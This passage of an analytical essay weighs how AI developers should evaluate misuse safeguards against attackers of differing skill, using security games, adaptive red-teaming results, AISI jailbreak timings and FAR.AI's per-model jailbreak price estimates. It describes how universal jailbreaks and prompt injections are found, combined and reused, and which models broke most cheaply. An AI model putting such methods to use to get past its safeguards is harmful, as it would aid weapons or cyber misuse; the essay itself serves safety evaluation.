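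The frameworks generally set no threshold for advanced persistent threats, the skilled and well-funded groups that often work for states. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms, but it concedes that they could do the most harm. It also leaves open whether developers should worry more about small amounts of help to many novices or about a large attack by a single actor. Developers could in principle compare the two by summing over types, but they would need values for *p*(*k*), *s*(*k*) and *d*(*k*), which the Forum does not supply.

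A recent lapse supports prioritizing basic attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the lower of its two grades of chemical and biological threat. Exploiting the gap required no technical skill, and even a highly skilled red team would not have found it by attacking the public product.

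### Planning a defence against several types

The Bayesian Stackelberg game is a standard method in security research for planning against a mixture of attackers. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a defence first, and the attacker observes it before choosing what to attack. The Bayesian version adds several attacker types and a prior, which is the defender's probability for each type. The defender works out how each type would respond to every possible defence and picks the defence with the lowest average loss, weighted by the prior.

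In a simple example, a developer can guard only one of two routes into a system on any given day. Casual attackers know only route A and do 1 unit of harm if it is unguarded. Experts know both routes, choose whichever the developer guards less often, and do 4 units of harm if they get in. Let *q* be the share of experts. If the developer always guards A, casual attackers fail and experts use B, so the average loss per attacker is 4*q*. If the developer divides its time equally between the routes, every attacker succeeds half the time and the average loss is 0.5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*.

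If 10% of attackers are experts, the developer loses 0.40 units per attacker by always guarding A and 0.65 by dividing the time equally. If 30% are experts, the losses are 1.20 and 0.95. The best choice changes at 20%, so the developer should leave the expert's route unguarded when the share of experts is below that. Dividing the time equally is also the worst-case defence, because it limits the loss to an expert to 2 units.

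*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to websites that keep switching between software configurations so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned. Each attacker type has a score from 0 to 10 for expertise in particular technologies. An attacker can use a known vulnerability if they know the technology it affects and have enough expertise to exploit it. The vulnerabilities and their severity come from a public database that security experts update daily, but a domain expert has to supply the attacker types and their probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues call it a strong assumption that anyone can specify those probabilities accurately, and they tested how their defence performs when the probabilities are wrong.

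The standard method also assumes that each type responds perfectly. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested whether a defender does better by modelling how people actually choose. In their experiments 547 people played the attacker in a total of 11,102 games. The players saw each target's reward, the penalty for being caught and the chance that a guard was present, and then chose one target. The fitted model gives each target a score of

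*w*₁ × (chance of a guard) + *w*₂ × (reward) + *w*₃ × (penalty)

where the weights *w* come from people's earlier choices. It then predicts that people choose high-scoring targets more often, but not always. Defences planned with this model did significantly better than a rival method that allows for human error without modelling it. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers. Even against these experts, the fitted defence outperformed one that assumed perfect rationality.

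This is good evidence that a defender can gain by planning for the people who actually attack, including skilled ones. But the conditions were favourable, because every player chose from a short list of targets with stated payoffs, and the researchers could record thousands of choices to estimate the weights. An AI developer may have comparable records for casual misuse, but is unlikely to have them for sophisticated attackers.

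### Weighting requests by how easily people can act on them

A harmful answer does damage only if somebody can act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that most safety tests ignore this and treat every answer the model should have refused as equally dangerous. Their metric is

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the act, given the answer

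The probability falls as the act requires more expertise, equipment and time and carries more legal risk. A language model grades both this overall burden and severity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and human annotators checked a sample of the burden grades.

Chen and colleagues then compared the harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations with those in four widely used safety benchmarks. The average cost was 1.35 and 1.13 in the two collections, and ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 across the benchmarks. Real users mostly asked for help with easy tasks, and the benchmarks contained more difficult ones.

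The models' refusals followed the opposite of the pattern that would score well on the metric. Among requests of middling severity, one open-weight model complied with 34.4% of those easiest to carry out and none of those hardest to carry out. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weakest against the threats that people are most able to carry out. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has a practical reason to test simple requests more thoroughly, since a benchmark full of elaborate plots could make a model look safer than it is in the hands of ordinary users.

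The metric has two weaknesses as a guide to the whole range of attackers. Its severity scale has only five steps, so if an evaluator multiplies the grades by probabilities, a catastrophe counts as five times the mildest harm. This skews the results toward frequent, minor harms. The data on real requests are also likely to miss skilled attackers, because the researchers used automated moderation tools to identify harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A moderation tool could well classify such requests as harmless, which would make expensive, expert misuse look rarer than it is.

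### Evidence for the distribution

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has measured what share of attackers on AI systems are at each level of sophistication. The values of *τ* come from laboratory games, and the priors in security games come from experts' judgment. An evaluator who wants to avoid an expensive test can choose a prior that makes the test look unnecessary, and no data would contradict it.

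One reply is that a developer may not need the exact distribution to make a decision. Sensitivity analysis tests this by varying the uncertain numbers and checking whether the best decision changes. In the example with two routes, the developer needs to know only whether experts make up more than 20% of attackers. If "experts" means everyone above level 3, their share reaches 20% at a *τ* of about 2.3. Any lower estimate supports guarding route A, so the decision is the same whether *τ* is 0.73 or 1.5.

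In the same analysis, the best choice also depends on how much harm experts do. If an expert does *D* times the harm of a casual attacker, the best choice changes when experts' share passes 1/(1 + *D*). This threshold is 20% when *D* = 4 but 1% when *D* = 99, and the share above level 3 exceeds 1% at any *τ* above about 0.83. An evaluator who is unsure whether an expert would do four times or a hundred times the harm cannot rely on experts being rare.

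A second reply is that developers see some real misuse and could use it to improve their priors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors included suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers and politically motivated individuals. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they "aren't typical misuse", so counting them would not give the shares *p*(*k*). The report is more informative about *s*(*k*) and *d*(*k*), and that evidence partly supports and partly weakens the case for covering common attackers.

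Covering common attackers helps because people with modest skill can now do more. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. If the model supplies the expertise, an attacker with little skill can have a high *d*(*k*), which gives a developer more reason to stop the many attackers like this.

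But the report also weakens the claim that the best-resourced actors gain little from AI. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used Claude at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and defence companies. The group presumably had other means, and apparently chose Claude because automation made its work faster. This is one group, and the evidence concerns cyber attacks, not weapons. Still, it is a counterexample to the Forum's suggestion from seven months earlier, and an evaluator should not set a state group's *d*(*k*) close to zero without checking what the model would add.

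Incident data, the third reply, could in time replace some of the judgment, and Google already considers past incidents when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. But developers record only the attackers they detect. Suppose the true *τ* is 1.5 and a developer detects half of the attackers up to level 3, but only one in twenty of those above it. Its records for the year would contain about 4,672 of the less sophisticated attackers and 33 of the others. The second group would make up 0.7% of the records but 6.6% of the population, and a Poisson distribution fitted to the recorded share would have a *τ* of about 0.74. The developer's evidence that attackers are mostly unsophisticated would then come largely from its own failure to notice the rest. It could correct the count by deliberately testing how often its monitoring catches skilled intruders.

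Rare disasters are even harder to estimate from incidents. If 10,000 attackers cause no catastrophe in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the same year, there could be thousands of records of small frauds and simple harmful requests, enough to estimate how often those succeed and whether a new safeguard has reduced them.

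## The case for testing with the strongest attacker available

A developer that cannot count its most sophisticated attackers can still hire someone with similar skills to test its system. Computer security testers have long asked whether a capable person who knows the defence can beat it, regardless of how many such people there are. One reason is that once an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, less skilled attackers can use it too, so the share of attackers who could have found it no longer limits the harm.

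### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through defectors and captured equipment, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a system. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They assume that attackers know the defence and adapt to it, and they usually define security against every attacker within some limit on computing power, so a proof of security also covers attackers nobody has encountered.

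Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that anyone who tests a language model's safeguards should make the same assumption, though they can't offer the same kind of proof. They write that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so testers should try as hard as possible to break the defense.

An adaptive attacker has no level in the cognitive hierarchy because it responds to the actual defence, not to a guess about what defenders do, as a level-*k* attacker does. An evaluator who tests with an adaptive attacker therefore doesn't need an estimate of *τ* or a theory of what attackers believe.

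### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. Researchers usually test such defences with a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that use little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attacker they thought most likely to beat each defence, adapted it to that defence and gave it a lot of computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers, and checked by hand that the successful attacks were genuine.

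Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. In the original evaluations, the majority of the 12 had attack success rates near zero. Two defences that make the user's task more prominent to the model had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters in the study failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

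On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, human attackers succeeded in every case, while an automated attacker succeeded in 69%. But the human figure combines all participants' results, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the automated attacker. An evaluator who wants the strongest attacker available probably needs many people as well as good software.

One of the experiments also measured how much it helps an attacker to know the design of MELON, a defence that relies on a prompt attackers are not supposed to know about. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Secrecy helped, but MELON still stopped only about a quarter of the attacks when its design was secret.

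These rates do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmarks its inventors had used. They also tested the defences mostly one at a time. Commercial systems combine several, though the researchers report that their attacks got past combinations of filters too. They tested whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and by their standard a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure. They accept that filters still help block unsophisticated attackers. A filter could therefore be worth using against common misuse even if it doesn't justify claiming that nobody can get through.

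### A game with three routes

A small game shows what a developer risks by preparing only for weaker attackers, and what the developer gives up to avoid that risk. Suppose a system has three routes to harm. An attacker who gets through does 3 units of harm by route 1, 2 units by route 2 and 1 unit by route 3. Each attacker tries one route, and the developer can guard only one at a time.

Level-0 attackers pick a route at random. Level-1 attackers assume the developer guards at random, so they choose route 1, where they can do the most harm. With *τ* = 1.5, a level-2 developer believes 40% of attackers are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It guards route 1, which stops every level-1 attacker. Level-0 attackers then cause an average of (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1 unit of harm each, so the developer expects 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units of harm per attacker.

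A level-2 attacker reasons about developers in the same way, and believes that 40% of them guard a route at random and 60% guard route 1. The attacker therefore takes route 2 and does 2 units of harm, five times what the developer expected. A red team of level-0 and level-1 attackers, in the proportions the developer assumed, would have measured 0.4 units and confirmed the developer's estimate. A single tester who studied the defence first would have reported 2 units.

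The worst-case defence guards route 1 for 60% of the time and route 2 for 40%, switching unpredictably. An attacker then does an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units on route 1, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on route 2, and 1 on route 3, which is always open. No attacker can expect to do more than 1.2 units, however many steps ahead they think. The table compares this mixed defence with two fixed ones, using the developer's 40:60 mix of levels 0 and 1 as the weak population.

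| Defence | Harm per attacker, weak population | Harm from a level-2 attacker | Harm from an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard route 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always guard route 2 | 2.33 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Guard route 1 for 60% of the time, route 2 for 40% | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Compared with always guarding route 1, the mixed defence adds 0.77 units of harm for every attacker from the weak population and prevents 0.80 units for every level-2 attacker. If only one attacker in ten is at level 2, it adds far more harm than it prevents. It breaks even when level-2 attackers make up about 49% of the total. If they do ten times as much harm as other attackers on the same route, the mixed defence prevents 8 units for each of them, and the break-even share falls to about 9%.

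A developer that knows the share of level-2 attackers, and knows that they will take route 2, does not need the mixed defence. The mixed defence uses one fixed defence 60% of the time and the other 40%, so its average harm is never lower than that of the better fixed defence. The developer should always guard route 1 if the share is below 49%, and always guard route 2 if it is above. With the tenfold harm, this threshold falls to 9%.

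Mixing helps when the developer does not know the share. With equal harm on each route, the mix leads to a loss of between 1.17 and 1.20 units per attacker, whatever the share is. The loss could range from 0.40 to 2.00 if the developer always guards route 1, and from 0 to 2.33 if it always guards route 2.

Always guarding route 2 also works only if skilled attackers keep choosing that route. If they know the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, they will move to route 1 and do 3 units of harm. Against attackers who adapt like this, the mix is the best defence at any share above 49%, even if the developer knows the share exactly.

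The game gives each attacker only one attempt. If a blocked attacker can try again without penalty, they will eventually find route 1 open and do 3 units of harm, whereas always guarding route 1 would have held them to 2. A developer that varies its defence therefore has to penalise failed attempts, for instance by closing accounts. The limit of 1.2 also applies only to the three routes the developer has listed. An unlisted fourth route worth 10 units would make the calculation useless, and a strong tester is more likely than a weak one to find such a route.

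### The UK institute's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises a test of the model's safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had access that real attackers would not have. They could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the automated monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and they could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

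OpenAI strengthened the system over several rounds of testing in response to the institute's findings, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact, so an attacker could have used most of its ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

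The institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. The company tried the best one on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The model solved 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. On this evidence alone, the safeguards would have looked nearly sound. But the institute's experts found working jailbreaks in hours, which fits the finding of Nasr and colleagues that people still discover attacks that programs miss. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI does not report the institute's results on the same benchmark.

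*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol with a cheaper automated test. But the testers had only an ordinary customer's access and used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the model. They also ran the test in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported.

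### Limits of the strongest tester

A developer may face stronger attackers than any tester it can find, and future attackers will have better AI models to help them. A test can also seem demanding but miss what a different tester would find. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and read their users' email. To test them against prompt injection, OpenAI used an automated attacker that refines each malicious email based on the agent's response. It failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human red-teamers did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies in response, and says the attacks typically required a good deal of preparation. An evaluator who assumed the automated attacker was the strongest available would have reported no weaknesses.

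People who favour strong testers don't need the best attacker in the world to learn something useful. A stronger tester leaves fewer attackers above the level the test covers, although the test doesn't measure the harm those few could do.

Another complaint about testing with the strongest attacker is that nearly every model fails. Davies, whose team has worked with most of the leading developers, reports a 100% success rate against frontier models, even though attacks have become much harder. A regulator who knows only that every model failed cannot tell which is the safest, and a developer that has greatly improved its safeguards gets the same result as one that has done nothing.

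Weaker tests can still show the difference between models, as FAR.AI's cost estimates do. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", based on these offline tests and on internal and external red-teaming.

Such results show progress, but not that a determined expert would fail. FAR.AI cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that withstanding its attacks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is "not a certificate of safety". A developer can use weaker tests to compare models and a strong one to check whether the best of them is secure. Strong tests can also give graded results. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates from 71% to 100%, and an evaluator can record how long each break took and how much of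 the model's ability it unlocked.

Testing with privileged access may instead overstate the risk. Kahn (2026), reporting on the test for *Fortune*, notes that the institute's access probably sped up its work and that a normal user could not easily repeat it. Kerckhoffs's principle justifies showing testers the safety policy, since a policy can leak and attackers can work out much of it by trial and error. The principle does not extend to the classifiers' live labels, which even an attacker who had stolen every design document would not see. That attacker would have to infer from refusals which layer had stopped an attempt.

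Access can also make up for a small team's lack of time and people. The institute had a few rounds of testing, while many more attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Outsiders have also found serious jailbreaks quickly. Kahn reports that researchers at Amazon found one in Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, and that it appears similar to those the institute found in GPT-5.6. Amazon's researchers are not typical users, but the case suggests that a skilled outsider can achieve nearly as much as a tester with privileged access. The institute's "hours" are not an estimate of how long such an outsider would need.

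Even an accurate test with a strong attacker doesn't measure how many real attackers could match the tester. A developer that assumes they all could will overestimate the harm and may spend too much on preventing it. Assuming that almost none could means guessing at the distribution of attacker skill, which is unmeasured. The case for covering common attackers is uncertain for the same reason.

Robust methods are a compromise between these assumptions. The developer lists every mix of attackers it considers plausible, works out the harm each defence would allow under each mix, and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. It doesn't have to say which mix is most likely.

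In the game with three routes, the plausible mixes could be those with *τ* between 0.98 and 2.21, the middle half of Camerer and colleagues' laboratory estimates. Throughout this range, every attacker at level 2 or above prefers route 2. Always guarding route 1 allows 0.89 units of harm per attacker when *τ* is 0.98 and 1.41 when it is 2.21. Always guarding route 2 allows 1.60 and 0.87 respectively. The mixed defence allows between 1.17 and 1.19 across the range, so its worst case is the least harmful of the three.

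The answer depends on which mixes of attackers the developer considers plausible. If it had good evidence that *τ* was no higher than 1.5, always guarding route 1 would allow at most 1.11 units, and the robust choice would be to go without the insurance. A single strong tester cannot supply that evidence. But if a tester finds that skilled attackers could do ten times the harm, the better route can change even if *τ* stays the same. At *τ* = 1.5, about 44% of attackers are at level 2 or above. The better route changes at 49% when harms are equal, but at only 9% when skilled attackers do ten times as much.

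## The case for measuring what a break costs

A red team that breaks a system can also record how much the break cost, and some evaluators would base the assessment on that figure. They would measure what an attacker must spend and compare it with each attacker's resources, instead of asking which attackers a test covered. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues take this idea from older security practice. Security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort an intruder needs to breach it, and accept that an intruder with enough resources could succeed. A developer of AI models would likewise try to make misuse too expensive for realistic attackers, but would not have to make it impossible.

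Suppose *N* people a year try to misuse a model, and *G*(*c*) is the share of them who could and would spend at least *c*. If the cheapest way through the safeguards costs *c*, at most *N* × *G*(*c*) of them get through. For example, if 10,000 people try and 1% of them could and would spend that much, at most 100 get through. Nobody has measured *G* for AI systems, or how attackers are distributed over levels of reasoning. But a red team can measure the cost of a break directly, and money and hours are easier to define than steps of reasoning.

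### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, a 40-fold difference.

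However, the two times measure different work. The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying an already public weakness on the first model, and 7 hours developing a new jailbreak for the second. The increase is still evidence of progress, because the testers would presumably have used a public method on the second model if they had found one that worked. But it does not show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder.

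AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the time needed depended heavily on the developer and the type of request. Davies, who leads its red team, says that the latest models from some developers take about 30 minutes to break and those from others take about five hours. Jailbreaks for requests that companies have worked less hard to block may take only about 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

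The cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested more recently, also took hours to break. The earlier figures are for biology, which developers defend unusually well, so this does not mean that progress has stopped.

Expert time is also only part of the cost of a break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using its own algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can spend money on queries instead of hiring an expert.

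### FAR.AI's price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures the cost of that kind of automated search. Timm and colleagues divided known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 building blocks that can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model.

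The researchers tried the combinations on four leading models in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In each field, they first tested each combination on eight harmful requests. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on a set of 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the full set in one or more fields. Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

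| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

This is a rare comparison of two levels of attacker on the same targets. The random program resembles a level-0 player, and the building blocks supply a list of meaningful actions to choose from, which a chatbot lacks. The red-teamer is harder to place in the cognitive hierarchy because the choices came from experience rather than a belief about the defender.

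On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. Skill made each try about 12 times as likely to produce a universal combination on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who measures what a break costs still has to consider how sophisticated the attacker is, because a skilled attacker needs fewer tries for the same break.

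Across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model, the rank correlation between the two attackers' success rates was 0.93, so the random search was a good guide to where the expert would do best. But both attackers used the same 67 blocks, which would make their results more alike, and two levels of sophistication are too few to predict how a third would do. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 Sol, which both of these attackers had failed to break.

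### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker drops a combination that fails on most of eight requests, and tests the promising ones on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is

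price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

with an increase if the successful combinations are near-duplicates of each other. Suppose that an attempt costs 10 cents, that one combination in ten passes the first screen, and that one in 50 proves universal. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, or 875 in all, and spends about $88.

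By this method, one universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The choice of method can change which field looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest field to break, at $24, but for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields that broke, at $206. But the ranking of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

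The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then at 95% confidence fewer than about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker should expect to test more than 333 to find one that does. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same models. The figure therefore partly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tested. The true price of this kind of search could be just above $14,000, or there may be no combination that works.

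The bound also applies only to this method of attack. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they were too expensive to run at this scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated attacks on those two models with 7,826 harmful requests and found that most of the remaining weaknesses were to adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's price for Fable 5 therefore omits the kind of attack most likely to work on it. The price also excludes an expert's pay, but seven hours of expert work would cost less than $14,000 at any rate below $2,000 an hour.

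The automated graders may also have made biology look safer than it is. In a sample that people checked by hand, the graders missed 20 of 60 successes in biology. If they missed a third of all successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The graders can't always have been that strict, because ten expert combinations passed in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But their misses weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 is safe in biology, where no expert combination passed.

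### Why a success rate needs a budget

Researchers report an attack's success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works, more often than the effort it takes. Suppose an attack works on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another. If the attacker can try ten times for each request, the success rate is 100% against both models, although the second takes ten times the effort.

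Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot the success rate against the computing the attacker has used so far, measured in arithmetic operations. The success rate rises with each further attempt, and they compare attacks by the computing used to reach 50%. They tested ten open models with three attacks: one that uses ready-made templates, one in which a second AI model rewrites the prompts, and one that needs access to the target's parameters. On an early version of the model Tulu 3, all three reached 100% within ten attempts, but reaching 50% took about 9 trillion operations with the templates, 11 trillion with the rewriting and 59 trillion with the attack that needs parameter access.

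The curves also showed that later training halved the compute needed for the least demanding attack on Tulu 3. After the first round of instruction training, this template attack needed 52 trillion operations to reach 50%, and the other two attacks never reached it. In the final version, the template attack needed only 26 trillion. The compute needed also differed by up to about five times between types of harm within a single model.

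The amount of computing an attack takes is not always a good measure of a model's resistance, though. The third attack took 20 times as much computing on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest. But the largest has 14 times as many parameters, so running it takes roughly 14 times as many operations. Much of the increase therefore comes from the model's size. Also, an outsider who attacks a commercial model pays the developer's fees, however many operations those fees cover.

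For such models, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) counts the queries an attacker sends to the target. It compares 11 attacks under equal query limits and finds that the best attack depends on the limit. Against one version of Llama 3.1, an attack that uses a second AI model to plan its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, while one that tries random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, the random attack succeeded more often, on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%. An evaluator who tested with only five queries would have picked the wrong attack to represent someone willing to send 100.

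Attacks also use resources other than queries. The most successful attack in the comparison averaged only four queries to the target, but it relied heavily on a second model to prepare them. It would suit an attacker who has plenty of computing power and wants to avoid notice. An attacker with little computing power might prefer random variations, which need no second model.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an even larger reversal. Under the original rules, one attack succeeded 32% of the time with a single response per request, and a second succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When the researchers gave the first attack five responses and limited the second to at most five, the first succeeded 66% of the time and the second 16%. They do not attribute the whole change to the number of responses, because the new rules also gave the second attack fewer starting points.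 They advise stating the budget with every result and, if possible, reporting results for several budgets.

*TRACE* (2026) measures an attack by its average effort per request divided by its success rate. An attack that uses 20 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests therefore needs 50 queries per success. On its cyber tests, OpenAI reported refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, these rates imply about 12 attempts per success against Astra and 2.4 against Sol. Astra requires nearly five times as many attempts, but 12 is still few. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never succeed however often an attacker tries.

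### Finding a method and reusing one

All these figures describe the work of finding a break, which attackers can skip if someone has already published a universal jailbreak. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave a clear example in *Security Stress Test*, which reports their tests of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three jailbreaks that required no advanced expertise each succeeded on more than 99% of requests overall.

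Somebody had written one of the three jailbreaks for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media. It worked on the new model without changes. Using it took about 15 minutes, while the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. These differences are small because the model was poorly defended. When a new jailbreak takes seven hours or more, a public one could save an attacker much more time.

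Suppose finding a universal jailbreak costs *F* and applying it to a request costs *m*. An attacker who makes *n* requests pays *F*/*n* + *m* for each. If *F* is $14,200, the search adds $14,200 to the cost of one request but only $14.20 to each of 1,000 requests. If the finder publishes the method, later attackers pay only *m*.

The limit of *N* × *G*(*c*) attackers can also fail when someone publishes a method, because one person's spending can lower the price for everyone. Suppose only one attacker in 10,000 would pay for the search and publish the result. A group of 10,000 attackers still has a 63% chance of including at least one such person. The price of finding a method is then a poor guide to the number of successful attackers, unless the developer blocks the method before many people use it. Developers of open-weight models like DeepSeek's cannot repair the copies that people have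 already downloaded.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on the weakest model they can reach. An attacker who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for about $200 has no reason to spend $14,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol. But a cheaper model may give worse help, so evaluators have to compare prices between models that can help do the same harm. Price also doesn't measure how much a jailbreak unlocks, which is one reason to grade severity separately, as Anthropic proposes in a draft framework.

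### What attackers can afford

No survey of attackers' budgets exists, but several developers and researchers have specified budgets in their threat models. The table compares some of these budgets with two of FAR.AI's prices: $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least $14,200 for the two strongest models.

| Attacker | Budget | $581 as a share of it | $14,200 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
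| Zhang's lowest grade | Under $1,000 | More than 58% | Not affordable |
| Clymer and colleagues' novice | Under $30,000 | More than 1.9% | More than 47% |
| Magic's malicious actor | $1 million of computing | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| Zhang's highest grade | $10 million or more | 0.006% or less | 0.14% or less |

Even the higher price would exclude only the poorest of these attackers, although it would use up much of a novice's money. The times also look small compared with a long project. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so a ten-hour jailbreak would take 1% of that.

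How much a price deters attackers also depends on their other costs and what they hope to gain. A $14,200 jailbreak adds only 7% to the cost of a weapons project that already needs $200,000 for equipment and materials. The same price is prohibitive for a fraudster who expects to make $500, unless they can reuse the jailbreak on many victims. Raising the price therefore deters casual and small-scale misuse more than it deters the few well-funded attackers who could cause a catastrophe.

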